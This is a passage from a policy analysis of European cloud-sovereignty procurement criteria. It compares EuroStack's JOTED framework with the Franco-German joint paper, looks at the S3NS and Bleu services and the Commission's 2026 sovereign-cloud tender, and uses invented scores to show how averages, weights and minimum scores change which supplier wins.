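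Without this split, a government could use far more open source and still let its makers go bankrupt. The region could hire somebody else to maintain the code, but nobody else would know it as well. But with separate contracts, if the system crashes on the first day of term, the integrator can blame the program and the makers can blame the installation, and the region has to work out who is right. A small town might reasonably prefer one supplier who is responsible for everything.

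### The JOTED framework

EuroStack favors the JOTED framework over a flexible list of criteria. Fermigier proposed JOTED in September 2025 and named it after the initials of its five dimensions. EuroStack wants to include it in a binding EU regulation on digital purchasing that would require public bodies to buy from a "Sovereign European Provider" unless there was no viable European alternative.

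A buyer would apply the dimensions in a fixed order, starting with jurisdiction, which is pass or fail. The supplier and every company above it must have their head offices in the EU, the European Economic Area or the European Free Trade Association, which also includes Switzerland. Europeans must hold more than half of the voting rights, and no single non-European owner may have a blocking minority. The core technology must not be subject to foreign export controls or restrictive licenses that somebody could use to disrupt the service. If a supplier fails any of these tests, the buyer rejects its bid without considering the price or the product.

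Next, the buyer sets minimum levels for technology, operations and data based on how sensitive the task is. EuroStack, for example, would require the highest ratings on data and operations for health records. The buyer then uses the economic dimension to help choose among the remaining bids.

| JOTED dimension | What EuroStack would require | Closest match in the joint paper |
|---|---|---|
| Jurisdiction | European head office and voting majority, no exposure to foreign export controls | Head office in the EU or, under conditions, a trusted partner state |
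| Operations | Data centres, control systems and all staff with privileged access in Europe | "Domestic control" of critical infrastructure |
| Technology | Mostly open source, with code that others can inspect and a service that others can take over | Open interfaces, exit plans, a role for open source |
| Economy | Most of the supplier's global research spending and staff for the core technology in Europe | Location of research and staff as possible indicators |
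| Data | All data, backups and logs in Europe, unreadable even to the provider | Standards left to the Commission |

Fermigier is right that EuroStack's requirements cover much the same subjects as the joint paper, but they are far more exact. A buyer can check whether Europeans hold more than 50% of the votes, but not whether a company does enough of its research in Europe when nobody has set a minimum. EuroStack also treats a cloud company in Oslo as European, which avoids the joint paper's odd result for Norway.

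JOTED's clearest advantage is its rule on export controls. EuroStack wrote the rule nine months before the June order, while the joint paper came out five days after the order and has no such criterion. Suppose a French-owned company with its head office in France had built a legal research service around Fable 5. The service would have stopped working properly when Anthropic switched the model off. An officer using JOTED would have had to ask about that risk before signing.

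The joint paper covers skills better than JOTED because it devotes a dimension to the ability to design and use technology, while JOTED concentrates on the supplier. EuroStack has since partly conceded the point. In its paper *More Sovereignty Measurements…Towards a Meta-Framework?*, Fermigier and Mark Neufurth of the German hosting company IONOS warn that a town with the most sovereign cloud in Europe is still vulnerable if it lacks the skills and contracts to leave it.

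Neufurth and Fermigier also compare JOTED with two German sets of criteria from spring 2026, which show that Germany has no single position either. ZenDiS, the government's centre for digital sovereignty, examines how independent a public office is in practice and takes no position on where its suppliers come from. The BSI's new criteria, called C3A, are much stricter than its older C5 catalogue, which any foreign company can pass. According to EuroStack, they include an EU head office, effective European control and a copy of the source code in the EU that is never more than 24 hours old. The data centre must also be able to run for up to 90 days cut off from networks outside the EU. But C3A is a baseline that buyers can adapt, while EuroStack wants the jurisdiction requirement to be compulsory.

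### Bleu and S3NS

EuroStack defines *sovereignty washing* as non-EU suppliers marketing special services as "sovereign" while the suppliers remain bound by foreign law. An example would be an American company that runs a data centre in Frankfurt through a German subsidiary and advertises a sovereign cloud. According to the Atlantic Council, Microsoft acknowledged under oath to the French Senate in 2025 that it "cannot guarantee" data sovereignty.

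The two services that Fermigier names are harder to judge because French companies control both. Thales controls S3NS, its joint venture with Google. S3NS's nearly 200 employees in France run the data centres and decide who can see the data. Thales' *S3NS receives SecNumCloud qualification* explains that each Google update first goes into a quarantine environment without customer data. S3NS's staff check how the new version behaves and decide whether to install it. They also have access to the source code.

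ANSSI's *Décision de qualification d'un service* (2025) certifies S3NS for three years and states that the service offers protection from non-EU law. SecNumCloud also requires suppliers to include a clause letting customers recover all their data, according to a government answer published by the Assemblée nationale.

The telecoms company Orange and the IT services company Capgemini each own half of Bleu, which offers Microsoft's Azure cloud and the Microsoft 365 office programs from data centres in France. Microsoft owns no shares but supplies practically all the core technology. Bleu's chief executive, Jean Coumaros, says in Capgemini's *From policy to platform* that customers include the power company EDF and the aircraft maker Dassault Aviation. Clapaud (2026) reported in *Le cloud Bleu est là* that Bleu became generally available in October 2026 with several dozen services.

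Sources conflict on Bleu's certificates. Fermigier's company Abilian says Bleu has ISO 27001, an international security standard, and HDS, the French certificate for hosting health data, but had passed only the first milestone for SecNumCloud. Coumaros speaks of an "ANSSI-certified environment". It is unclear whether ANSSI has granted the SecNumCloud certificate since Abilian's assessment.

Fermigier fears that the compensation rule would let Bleu and S3NS make up for a "jurisdictional dependency" with a good economic score. This is the weakest part of his commentary, because both services have French parents and can meet the criterion on the top holding company without compensation. Abilian itself gives Bleu full marks for EU control and for being under EU law alone, but zero for the origin of its intellectual property. The dependency is mainly technological, and the ownership criterion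 that CNLL welcomed would not exclude either service. JOTED's rules on licenses and open source would probably exclude both.

Whether that would be right depends on which danger concerns the buyer. If an American court wants a patient's file, S3NS offers good protection. If Washington forbids Google to send software updates to France, S3NS can keep running for a while, but its software will gradually become less secure. The Commission drew a similar distinction in April 2026, when it awarded a €180 million cloud contract to four bidders. The one using S3NS reached level 2, while the other three reached level 3. EuroStack thinks level 2 is too low for purchases that touch essential security interests. The result supports EuroStack in one respect, because three bidders showed that a public buyer could demand more. French buyers also have other certified options, since OVHcloud's public cloud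 and the infrastructure service of Numspot, another French company, had qualified for SecNumCloud by September, according to LeMagIT's *SecNumCloud* (2026).

Coumaros, who is defending his own product, replies that "digital autarky does not exist". He points out that many European clouds run on foreign hardware and on VMware, which the American company Broadcom owns. EuroStack does not demand autarky, and for hardware it asks only for a documented plan to reduce the risk. But a strict reading of its rule on core technology could disqualify a European cloud that relies on VMware, so the rule might exclude some of the companies it is supposed to help.

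### What the governments can answer

The governments have not publicly replied to CNLL in any detail, but they could start by citing the joint paper's requirement of cost efficiency. EuroStack's exception for cases without a "viable" European alternative would limit the extra cost, but someone has to decide what "viable" means. For example, a European spreadsheet program might open 95% of a city's files but fail on the ones that calculate its payroll.

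A stronger reply is that the ownership test is disproportionate. EuroStack adjusts its technical requirements to the risk, but not its ownership test. A town renting a cloud service for booking tennis courts would have to reject an American-owned supplier, just as a police force would. The governments can fairly say that this does little for security. EuroStack's best response is that the rule is also industrial policy, since European suppliers need ordinary customers to grow. That aim is sensible, but it makes the rule harder to defend under trade law.

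EuroStack argues that its rule is compatible with the World Trade Organization's procurement agreement because the agreement has an exception for purchases "indispensable for national security", and that all of the public sector's digital infrastructure qualifies. This is convincing for a police database but weak for software for running tennis courts. The joint paper is also poorly suited to supporting this argument, because the governments explicitly excluded national security from it.

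In August 2026 France adopted a firm rule for a narrower area. Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu issued an order that makes SecNumCloud compulsory when the state puts its most sensitive data in a private company's cloud, according to *La norme de sécurité SecNumCloud 3.2 devient obligatoire pour les données* (Boero, 2026). Ministries can no longer weigh ownership against price for such data, though they can still choose S3NS, which uses Google's software.

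## The case against judging suppliers by where they come from

Responding to the joint paper on 17 June, the German internet industry association eco said buyers should judge suppliers by whether they meet specific requirements on security, data protection and transparency, and whether their customers can really switch, rather than by country of origin. Two weeks earlier, just before the Commission presented CADA, eco (2026) had asked for "technically verifiable" criteria and rejected "politically motivated whitelists" of approved countries. The joint paper's opening to trusted partner states would need such a list. EuroStack also dislikes that clause but, unlike eco, would judge suppliers by who owns them.

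### What a buyer would check instead

Bitkom's *Assessing Cloud Sovereignty* (2026) gives the most detailed alternative. Bitkom wants buyers to assess each use separately and to accept technical, contractual and organisational safeguards as ways of managing a foreign dependency. It represents more than 2,300 digital companies, including almost all the global ones. 82% of its members have their headquarters in Germany and 7% in the United States.

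At the hospital in Bremen, this could mean encrypting patient records before they leave the building and keeping the key on site. The hospital would also want outside experts to be able to read the supplier's source code, and it would test how long it takes to move the records elsewhere. A supplier could pass or fail these tests whether it is American or German.

Encryption has a limit, because an AI assistant can't summarise encrypted records. A hospital that uses one in the cloud has to let somebody's computer decrypt the data. Bitkom suggests *confidential computing*, in which a processor works on the data in a sealed area that the cloud company's staff can't see into. This helps, but the hospital then has to trust the processor's maker, which is usually American.

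The German public banks' association (VÖB, 2026) proposes questions about AI that the joint paper does not include. It thinks a bank should know where its supplier trains and runs a model, whether the supplier may use the bank's prompts for training, and whether the bank can change models without disproportionate disruption. The association does not want CADA's grades to divide the market mainly by ownership or origin.

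American companies, which have more to lose, make much the same argument in the German parliament's lobbying register. Google's *Keine restriktiven Souveränitätskriterien zulasten globaler Anbieter im Cloud, AI and Development Act* (2026) warns that CADA's criteria would endanger proven partnerships. Cloudflare's *Cloud and AI Development Act (EU)* (2026) defines autonomy as free choice, interoperability and open standards.

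### Origin as a guide to risk

Many problems between customers and suppliers have little to do with the supplier's nationality. A European company could have had the same outage as Cloudflare, and a second supplier would have helped the affected websites more than a rule about where suppliers are based.

Lock-in isn't specifically American either. Henri d'Agrain, the general delegate of CIGREF, the association of large French users, testified under oath to the French parliamentary inquiry on 30 April. He said that European suppliers can exploit captive customers too, and gave as an example the German company SAP, which its customers often complain about (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 36*, 2026). *Eckpunkte zur deutsch-französischen Digitalpolitik* (2025), which the association eco wrote two months before the Berlin summit, had already warned the two governments against replacing one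 dependency with another.

The US Chamber of Commerce, the main American business lobby, thinks CADA confuses whether a customer controls the system it buys with where the seller has its headquarters. Heiber, Torres and Bradley (2026) call the result "good old-fashioned industrial policy". EuroStack would probably not object to that label, but the Chamber is right that a rule meant to build an industry needs a different justification from a rule meant to protect patient records.

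### Prices and security

If a tender excludes most of the large suppliers, the rest have less reason to keep prices low. The *Joint statement by international industry associations* (2026), which Australian, Canadian and Japanese groups signed with the technology lobby CCIA Europe, predicts higher costs for European customers. Heiber and his colleagues write that higher prices for governments are "not hypothetical". Neither text gives a figure or cites a study.

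The best available cost figures come from two studies that CIGREF commissioned from the economic consultancy Asterès. For the first, published in April 2025, economists examined the bills, contracts and software use of six companies in different sectors and extrapolated to the European economy. They estimated that European businesses and public bodies spend €264 billion a year on software and cloud services from American companies, or 83% of their total spending on such services. Six companies are a very small sample for an estimate of that size, though d'Agrain said the result was consistent with other market data.

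The second study covered 54 companies in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Belgium. D'Agrain told the inquiry that, in the preliminary results, prices were rising by about 9% a year, when he would have expected about 2.7%, and that the excess was costing Europe €68 billion a year. CIGREF's members pay these bills, so they have an interest in showing that the increases are unreasonable.

Neither study estimated the cost of an ownership rule. The results weaken the Chamber's argument, since Europe's fairly open market has not protected customers from steep price rises, but they don't show that excluding American suppliers would lower prices. If only two or three European companies could bid for the Bremen hospital's contract, they might eventually raise their prices too. Settling the point would require comparing bids for similar services with and without an ownership rule, and nobody in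 this dispute has offered such a comparison.

The security argument is also plausible but unmeasured. Bitkom warns that rules on where data must stay can get in the way of security work across borders. If an attacker tries a list of stolen passwords on a hospital in Sydney and, an hour later, on one in Bremen, a supplier that can compare the login records from both may recognise the attack in time. EuroStack would keep all these logs in Europe, which could make the comparison harder, though a supplier could share a description of the attack without moving the logs.

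### Retaliation and exports

The US government has expressed its position mostly through threats. In December 2025 its top trade official threatened to use "every tool" against European service companies such as DHL, Siemens and Spotify if Brussels did not stop "harassing" American technology firms, according to Bloomberg's *US Trade Wars Look Set to Ensnare Services Economy* (2025). One option was an investigation under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which would allow Washington to impose fees and other restrictions. In April, before the Commission had published its proposal for CADA, the trade representative, Jamieson Greer, appeared before Congress, where a congressman counted CADA among the EU policies that "disproportionately target US companies", according to *Jamieson Greer on Not Getting Fooled by Discriminatory EU Tech Regulations* (2026).

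D'Agrain thinks American pressure has worked before. In his account, two American technology associations complained to the Biden administration in May 2023 about the draft European cloud certificate, EUCS, and Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, sent European governments a diplomatic note about it that September. On 30 October, Germany still supported protection from foreign law in a joint statement with France and Italy. A month later it had changed its position, which d'Agrain attributes largely to its carmakers' dependence on American buyers. This is his own analysis, and the dates alone don't prove that American pressure caused the change.

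But even if Europe dropped every rule about suppliers' ownership and head offices, it could still face American complaints about other measures. In *Trump Admin Is Right to Use Section 301*, ITIF, a Washington think tank that supports retaliation, objects to the Digital Markets Act (the EU's competition law for large platforms) and to a decision against Google's parent company, Alphabet.

The International Center for Law & Economics, an American research group, argues that sovereignty requirements in EUCS would break the World Trade Organization's agreement on services because they would in effect set a quota of zero for foreign suppliers. That agreement largely exempts what governments buy for their own use, so the argument is stronger against rules for banks or power companies than against a ministry's choice of cloud provider.

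European companies also do very sensitive work for foreign governments. Heiber (2026), in *Sovereignty Shouldn't Mean Exclusion*, points out that the Italian group Leonardo supplies key parts for American ballistic missile submarines, that Airbus is helping to build 42 satellites for a Pentagon network, and that Thales makes electronic covers for American passports. Thales benefits from ownership limits in France through S3NS, which it controls, but could lose a lot if Washington copied them.

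Heiber asks Europe to match American openness, but the United States is less open than he suggests. Foreign-owned companies there must normally accept limits on their owners' influence before they can handle classified information, an arrangement similar to S3NS. D'Agrain told the inquiry that FedRAMP, the security approval for cloud services sold to American federal agencies, excludes most foreign suppliers in practice, though it is not presented as a rule about origin.

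### Governments that doubt ownership rules

The Government of Sweden's *A cloud policy for Sweden* calls for Europe to become more autonomous "in an open manner" and keep the benefits of working with global partners. Erik Slottner, Sweden's minister for public administration, told reporters in June that the essential thing was to process European data in Europe or under European law. He also wanted customers to be able to move their data if they came to distrust a system, according to Agence Europe's *EU Member States say Tech Sovereignty Package is moving in the right*. Svenskt Näringsliv, the country's main employers' organisation, wants to strengthen Europe by attracting investment and keeping access to global cloud and AI services.

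A government can doubt ownership rules and still resent the American campaign against them. The Netherlands, which opposed the ownership rules in EUCS, has wanted to keep technical certificates separate from political judgments about suppliers. D'Agrain says that it also feared losing access to the American market and American security guarantees. But in 2026, the Dutch government was asked about a Reuters report that Washington had told its diplomats to fight data sovereignty initiatives. It wrote in response that rules must not be changed under pressure from other countries.

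Wildberger also has sympathy for this side. Eight days before he presented the joint paper, he told his EU colleagues that "market shares are won; they cannot simply be decreed". He mentioned two of Germany's largest cloud contracts, which European bidders had won because, he said, they were the most competitive on every criterion. If that is true, European suppliers can sometimes win without preferential treatment.

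### CIGREF and sovereignty as a power of the state

CIGREF's view that only a state can be sovereign follows from the word's traditional meaning. D'Agrain defined sovereignty for the inquiry as the exclusive power to govern a territory and its people, subject to the international commitments a state has freely accepted. By that definition, a cloud service can't be sovereign, whoever owns it, because it governs no territory or people. He called most talk of "sovereign solutions" a kind of intellectual laziness.

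D'Agrain thinks companies should aim for *resilience*, the ability to absorb a shock and keep working. CIGREF takes this definition from DORA, the EU's regulation on the digital resilience of banks and other financial firms. He sees sovereignty policy as a job for governments and the EU, through regulation, investment and public purchasing. He would start by enforcing competition law against the dominant suppliers because they are dominant, regardless of their nationality.

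A company that follows CIGREF's advice works out which dependencies could stop its business and pays to reduce those, but it need not prefer European products. D'Agrain described a French member that does more than half its business in the United States, partly with federal agencies, and cannot realistically avoid Microsoft. Most large members now plan to keep their most sensitive data on their own machines and knowingly use American services for the rest. Some spread their work over several suppliers, which means training staff on more than one system.

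CIGREF's members spend nearly €100 billion a year on IT worldwide, more than twenty times as much as the French state. If these companies see no business reason to change, government purchasing can move only a small part of the market. Cyrielle Chatelain, the inquiry's rapporteur, described a vicious circle in which companies wait for the state to act, while the state helps European suppliers that then can't find enough private customers.

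CADA might weaken this separation between companies and states. It would let the Commission extend sovereignty risk assessments to private companies in certain sectors, according to Jones Day's *European Commission's Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* (2026). CCIA Europe's *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation* (2026) warns that the rules could reach thousands of organisations, including banks and energy companies. The German banking industry wants the relevant article deleted, and Deutsche Kreditwirtschaft's *Stellungnahme Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* (2026) argues that banks already have to follow DORA.

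CIGREF still disagrees with eco about foreign law. It wants an EU cloud certificate with optional labels, including one for protection from non-European laws. D'Agrain calls the distinction between technical and political risks artificial, because a customer who loses access to data has a security problem whatever the cause. The argument deserves some weight because CIGREF represents buyers, who would have to pay for the extra protection.

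### When a government orders the supplier to stop

A supplier can meet every technical requirement on Bitkom's list and still have to obey its own government. Anthropic had to switch off its newest models nine days after the Commission presented CADA. Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans* calls the coincidence instructive. Encryption would have kept customers' data secret, but they would still have lost access to the models.

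Slottner's answer to a possible "kill switch" is to make data easy to move. That works well when the replacement is simple, such as a second chatbot that the customer has already tested. But it doesn't help much if the service stops before the customer has finished moving. The June order took effect at once, while leaving VMware, the software on which many companies run their servers, can take three to five years, according to d'Agrain.

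Opponents of origin rules could respond by proposing a stricter test of conduct, such as the BSI's 90-day isolation requirement, which a supplier from any country can try to meet. But a subsidiary wholly owned by an American company cannot credibly promise to ignore an order that binds its parent, so to assess this risk the buyer has to know who controls the supplier.

Even the associations partly accept this. In June eco welcomed the aim of dealing with "governmental influence" over suppliers, and legal sovereignty is one of the four objectives Bitkom would prioritise. Bitkom would reserve the highest sovereignty grades for clearly defined, security-critical uses, while EuroStack would apply its ownership test to every public purchase. The two could probably agree on a city's ambulance dispatch system, but they would disagree about its payroll software, which the city could manage without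 for a few days but might need years to replace.

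## Whether strength on one criterion may make up for weakness on another

Few products do well on every criterion. A payroll service may have a European owner but no practical way to export twenty years of records, while an American rival can export them in an afternoon. Under the compensation rule, a strength on one criterion can make up for a weakness on another, but the French and German governments set no scale, weights or minimum scores. Each buyer therefore has to decide how much a strength is worth, which can change which supplier gets the contract.

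### Averages and minimums

A buyer who has scored a cloud service on several dimensions must choose between requiring a minimum average and requiring a minimum score on each dimension. Schools face the same choice when deciding whether a pupil moves up a year. A pupil who gets 2 out of 10 in maths and 9 in both French and history has an average of 6.7. She moves up at a school that requires an average of 5, but repeats the year at one that requires at least 4 in every subject.

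People who build indexes of national wellbeing have to decide whether a high income can make up for poor health, and they have argued about this for decades. *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing* (da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues, 2026) calls the ordinary average "fully compensatory", because points in one dimension always replace points in another at the same rate. With equal weights, an extra point for infrastructure makes up for a lost point on foreign control, even if the service had only one point there. A minimum is "non-compensatory", because no number of points elsewhere can make up for missing it.

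The geometric mean lies between the two. For six scores, the buyer multiplies them together and takes the sixth root. A low score lowers the result more than it would in an ordinary average, and a zero makes the result zero. The UN's Human Development Index uses this method. da Silva Vieira and colleagues compare a country that scores 0.5 on two measures with one that scores 1 and 0. Both have an ordinary average of 0.5, but the second has a geometric mean of 0.

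People usually choose weights to express how important each dimension is. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) explains that, in an average, weights determine how much a gain on one dimension offsets a loss on another. If a buyer gives infrastructure twice the weight of enforcement, one extra point for infrastructure makes up for two lost points on enforcement, though the buyer may only have meant that power cuts are a serious problem.

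### Three invented services

The services and scores below are invented. Each service gets a score from 0 (worst) to 4 (best) on each of the joint paper's six dimensions. Service A is a European-owned cloud with a small engineering team and few data centres. Service B is American technology run by a European-owned operator, and its customers find it hard to leave. Service C is a hyperscaler's EU region, with excellent engineers and data centres but an American parent company.

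| Dimension | A: European-owned cloud | B: US technology, European operator | C: hyperscaler's EU region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Skills and research | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Value creation | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Data protection | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Substitutability | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Infrastructure | 2 | 3 | 4 |

A buyer who weights all six dimensions equally gets averages of 3.17 for A, 2.50 for B and 2.33 for C. With a pass mark of 2.5, A and B pass and C fails.

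A small hospital with two IT staff and a history of power cuts would have good reason to double the weights of skills and infrastructure. The averages would then be 2.88 for A, 2.50 for B and 2.75 for C. All three would pass, and C, the hyperscaler, would overtake B, the European operator, although the services themselves had not changed. Even if the hospital gave C a 0 on enforcement, treating it as entirely under foreign control, C would still pass with 2.63.

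If the hospital instead requires at least 2 points in every dimension, only A passes. B fails on substitutability, and C fails on substitutability and enforcement.

A buyer can also change the result without meaning to. The governments list eight criteria under skills, seven each under enforcement and infrastructure, five under substitutability and four under value creation. Data protection has no list, so it counts here as one item. An official who enters these 32 items in a spreadsheet and weights them equally gives skills a quarter of the total weight and data protection about 3%. If each item gets its dimension's score, C passes with 2.56 and B fails with 2.44.

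| Rule | A | B | C | Who passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, average of at least 2.5 | 3.17 | 2.50 | 2.33 | A and B |
| Skills and infrastructure doubled, average of at least 2.5 | 2.88 | 2.50 | 2.75 | A, B and C |
| Every listed criterion equal, average of at least 2.5 | 3.03 | 2.44 | 2.56 | A and C |
| Equal weights, geometric mean of at least 2.5 | 3.03 | 2.33 | 2.00 | A |
| At least 2 in every dimension (lowest score given) | 2 | 1 | 1 | A |
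| At least 3 in every dimension (lowest score given) | 2 | 1 | 1 | Nobody |

The joint paper is compatible with every row. It comes closest to a weighting where the governments call enforcement and skills "foundational". Doubling the weights of those two dimensions gives 3.13, 2.50 and 2.38, and C fails again. But the governments do not tie the label to any weight, so buyers in Leipzig and Lyon could reasonably differ on whether to rely on it.

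Equal weights don't avoid the problem either, because equal weighting is still a weighting, as the OECD's handbook points out. The handbook also warns about double counting when measures overlap. Open source or open standards appear in three of the joint paper's dimensions, so a closed product could lose points three times for one fault. A buyer who thinks that is too harsh would have to correct for it.

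A comes first in all the averages in the example. This fits the results of da Silva Vieira and colleagues, who ran 17 methods on an invented set of ten countries and found that the rankings were similar under most methods and differed mainly for countries with unbalanced profiles. The compensation rule therefore matters most for services like B and C, which are excellent in some respects and poor in others, and which Europeans argue about most.

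### The choices the European Commission made

The European Commission had already faced these choices in its Cloud Sovereignty Framework of October 2025, where it gave minimum levels priority over the weighted score. The table lists each objective's weight and some of the requirements for level 2, the minimum in the tender.

| Objective | Weight in the score | Among the requirements for level 2 |
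|---|---|---|
| Strategic | 15% | The service keeps running if the technology supplier withdraws |
| Legal and jurisdictional | 10% | A separate legal entity, with limited exposure to export controls |
| Data and AI | 10% | Full control over encryption, location and deletion of data |
| Operational | 15% | Local operation, though experts from outside the EU may be necessary |
| Supply chain | 20% | Documentation for most of the chain, audits of critical suppliers |
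| Technology | 15% | Services that work at least partly with other systems |
| Security and compliance | 10% | Local security operations, with audits allowed |
| Environmental sustainability | 5% | A documented and transparent approach |

Suppliers answer a questionnaire in which each possible answer carries points and an assurance level. To calculate the score, the buyer divides the points a supplier earned on each objective by the maximum, multiplies the result by the objective's weight, and adds up the results for all eight objectives. For example, a supplier with 30 of 40 points on the supply chain gets 15 of the available 20 percentage points. The Commission does not average the assurance levels.

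The European Commission also limited the levels to the critical parts of a service, which must include at least computing, storage, networks, security and the system that controls who may log in. The buyer decides what else is critical. A weak add-on for making charts would lower a supplier's score but need not lower its level. Even the levels therefore allow some compensation, but only for weakness in non-critical parts.

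The weights drew criticism at once. Legal exposure counts for only a tenth of the score, half as much as the supply chain. The European Commission explained that the tender already contained strong safeguards on law and security. That is a fair reason for this tender, but a town that copied the weights without the safeguards would give foreign law much less attention than the Commission did.

Fermigier (2025), in *Comparing the European Commission's Cloud Sovereignty Framework with the EuroStack Proposal*, asked whether a supplier outside the EU could offset a poor score on the strategic and legal objectives, which together carry 25% of the weight, with a good score on the rest. On the total score alone, it could. A supplier with no points on those two objectives and full marks on the rest would get 75%. A European rival with full marks on the two would need more than two-thirds of the remaining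 weighted points to beat it. But the buyer rejects any supplier with a level below 2 on legal exposure before comparing scores. Fermigier's main worry was that a buyer could set the minimum too low.

CISPE, an association of European cloud providers, rejected the idea of a score. Its paper *No Such Thing as “75% Sovereign”* (2025) compares sovereign clouds with organic food, which is either organic or not, and objects that suppliers can hide "inconvenient truths" in an average of weighted averages. But the organic label also depends on a chosen threshold, since the EU allows it on processed food if at least 95% of the farm ingredients are organic. CISPE's objection to the score's name is reasonable, though, because a buyer who reads "75%" may not realise that the missing quarter concerns who controls the supplier.

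### What happened in the tender

The tender was for cloud services on which EU institutions can run their own applications for up to six years, and the Commission announced the four winners on 17 April 2026. Three reached level 3. They were the German company STACKIT, the French company Scaleway, and the Luxembourg telecoms company Post Telecom in a joint bid with the French companies OVHcloud and CleverCloud. The fourth, a group led by the Belgian telecoms company Proximus, used S3NS's Google-based cloud and reached only level 2.

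CISPE had predicted that most European providers would score lower than foreign hyperscalers. The result offers little support for this, since European companies lead all four winning groups and three of the groups use technology they develop themselves. But the European Commission's *Commission advances cloud sovereignty through strategic procurement* (2026) does not include the scores or a list of losing bidders. The hyperscalers may have failed to meet the minimum, or may not have bid. In either case, the weights would not have been used to compare them with European providers.

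The Next Web's *EU awards its €180 million sovereign cloud contract to four European providers* (2026) interprets the choice of Proximus as a decision that sovereign operation can compensate for foreign technology. The Commission's method doesn't quite allow this, because S3NS had to reach the minimum of level 2 on technology and on the supply chain separately, however strong its European operation was. The Commission could accept Google's software because level 2 permits a good deal of foreign technology. If the minimum had been level 3, the Proximus group would have failed, whatever its score.

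The decision is easier to challenge with a minimum than with an average, because critics can ask whether level 2 is enough for a particular use instead of having to argue about dozens of points and eight weights. The Commission said the winners "cannot be blocked by a non-EU third party", but a level 2 service can still lose its security updates.

The Commission can also use the weaker service without treating it as equal to the others, because the assessments let it decide during the contracts which systems each provider may run. An institution could put its public event calendar on the level 2 cloud and its staff medical files on a level 3 cloud. The Commission also awarded four contracts to avoid depending on one provider. One supplier's strengths therefore make up for another's weaknesses, which is safer than relying on such trade-offs within a single supplier, provided that the institutions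 can move their applications between clouds.

### The case for letting strengths count

The best argument for letting strengths make up for weaknesses is that no service is strong on every criterion. The Commission's tender attracted some of Europe's leading cloud companies, but none of the winners reached level 4, because Europe depends on others for chips. A buyer that insisted on level 4 for every objective would have had nobody to buy from. In the invented example, the buyer has nobody to buy from once it raises the minimum from 2 to 3.

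High minimums can also exclude small European companies that use only a little American software. The BSI asks in its C3A criteria for a daily copy of the source code and the ability to repair the software independently in an emergency. According to heise online's *Criticism of BSI framework*, CISPE objects that no mid-sized European company has the bargaining power to get such access from a global software group. A large project such as Delos, the cloud that SAP runs on Microsoft technology, could meet the requirement. A rule meant to reduce dependence on American software could then favour a company that sells it over small European competitors.

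CISPE represents companies that would lose business under those rules, and the BSI meant its draft to be demanding. Luise Kranich, head of the BSI's technology strategy department, said the office had tried the draft out on American companies and would consider it too lenient if they found it easy to meet. The criteria are also voluntary, as arc42's *C3A* notes, so a small town could leave out the source code requirement. CISPE's objection would be much more serious if a law made every criterion compulsory.

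Minimums also produce some odd results. An invented service D with 2 points in each of the six dimensions would pass where B fails, although B has a higher average and beats D on four dimensions. And because A has exactly 2 points on skills and on infrastructure, one stricter assessor could eliminate it. A score of 1 on skills would lower A's average only from 3.17 to 3.00, but the minimum of 2 would leave the buyer with no supplier. B's average of exactly 2.50 is just as fragile, but with six minimums there are six places where one disputed point can decide the result.

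Letting a strength make up for a weakness is sensible for an unimportant service. If a tennis club's booking system stops, players can phone. A town that rejected the system because of an imperfect exit plan would be spending money to avoid a minor risk. The governments acknowledge this by tying the rule to risk, with stricter requirements in critical environments. But they set no level of risk above which a strength can no longer offset a weakness. They could, for example, have allowed such offsetting for tennis court bookings and forbidden it for ambulance dispatch.

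### The case against

Strength on other criteria cannot make up for the risk that a supplier will cut off its service. Good documentation and fast data centres are useful only while the service is running. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in June, a company that depended on it lost the whole service, including every feature it had liked. In an average, this risk is only one low score among several, so high scores for documentation and speed can offset it, even though a cut-off would take away those benefits too.

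Fermigier's objection to the compensation rule is sound in this respect, even if Bleu and S3NS are poor examples. A supplier's contribution to the European economy doesn't help a customer whose service has stopped. An American company could employ a thousand people in Munich and still have to obey an order from the US government. Although a high score for value creation is a reason to welcome the company to Munich, it doesn't show that the hospital in Bremen can rely on it.

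The geometric mean reduces the danger but does not remove it. At C's scores, offsetting a small loss on enforcement would take a gain on infrastructure about four times as large, whereas an ordinary average with equal weights would require only an equal gain. Yet C still gets a result of 2.00 with a single point on enforcement. As da Silva Vieira and colleagues note, the geometric mean works as a veto only when a score is exactly zero. A buyer that wants a real minimum has to apply it when combining the scores.

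Some strengths reduce the harm from a cut-off, and a good rule would distinguish them from the rest. A hospital that has rehearsed moving its records to another supplier can survive losing its current one. Substitutability can therefore partly make up for weak enforcement, because it limits the same damage, while jobs in Munich can't. A buyer could require at least 2 points on enforcement or at least 3 on substitutability. A and B would pass this test, and C would fail because it is exposed to foreign orders and hard to leave. The test would still miss another problem with B, whose customers can't leave and so have little defence against a large price rise.

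A minimum protects only against the weaknesses it tests for. CISPE found that C3A requires European control of the main cloud provider, but requires only that subcontractors have a registered main branch in Germany or elsewhere in the EU. A European provider could pass and still depend on an American company for its servers. The Commission's tender questions covered suppliers further down the chain, but took considerable work. A minimum with a gap like C3A's may even be worse than a low average, because officials who see a pass may not check further.

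### A trial that could settle it

Somebody will have to decide whether a service like B belongs in the catalogue of sovereign products that BMDS announced for the Forum for the Future. The Forum could test the joint paper on real services before publishing the catalogue.

The organisers could choose about a dozen cloud services, including European clouds, European-run clouds with American software, and hyperscalers' EU regions. A French team and a German team would score each service separately, once for booking tennis courts and once for dispatching ambulances, using only the joint paper as guidance. If one team gave a service 4 for enforcement and the other gave it 1, the criteria would be too vague, and no method of combining the scores could fix that.

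If the teams mostly agreed, the organisers could recalculate the results with different weights, pass marks and minimums. The OECD's handbook recommends this kind of test, and also recommends leaving out individual measures to see whether the ranking changes. The organisers could start from the calculator that the Commission offers with its framework, which lets buyers adapt the points for each answer. If nearly the same services passed under every reasonable rule, the dispute over compensation would matter much less than it seems to. The invented example suggests that services like B and C would keep changing places, but it was built with strong contrasts.

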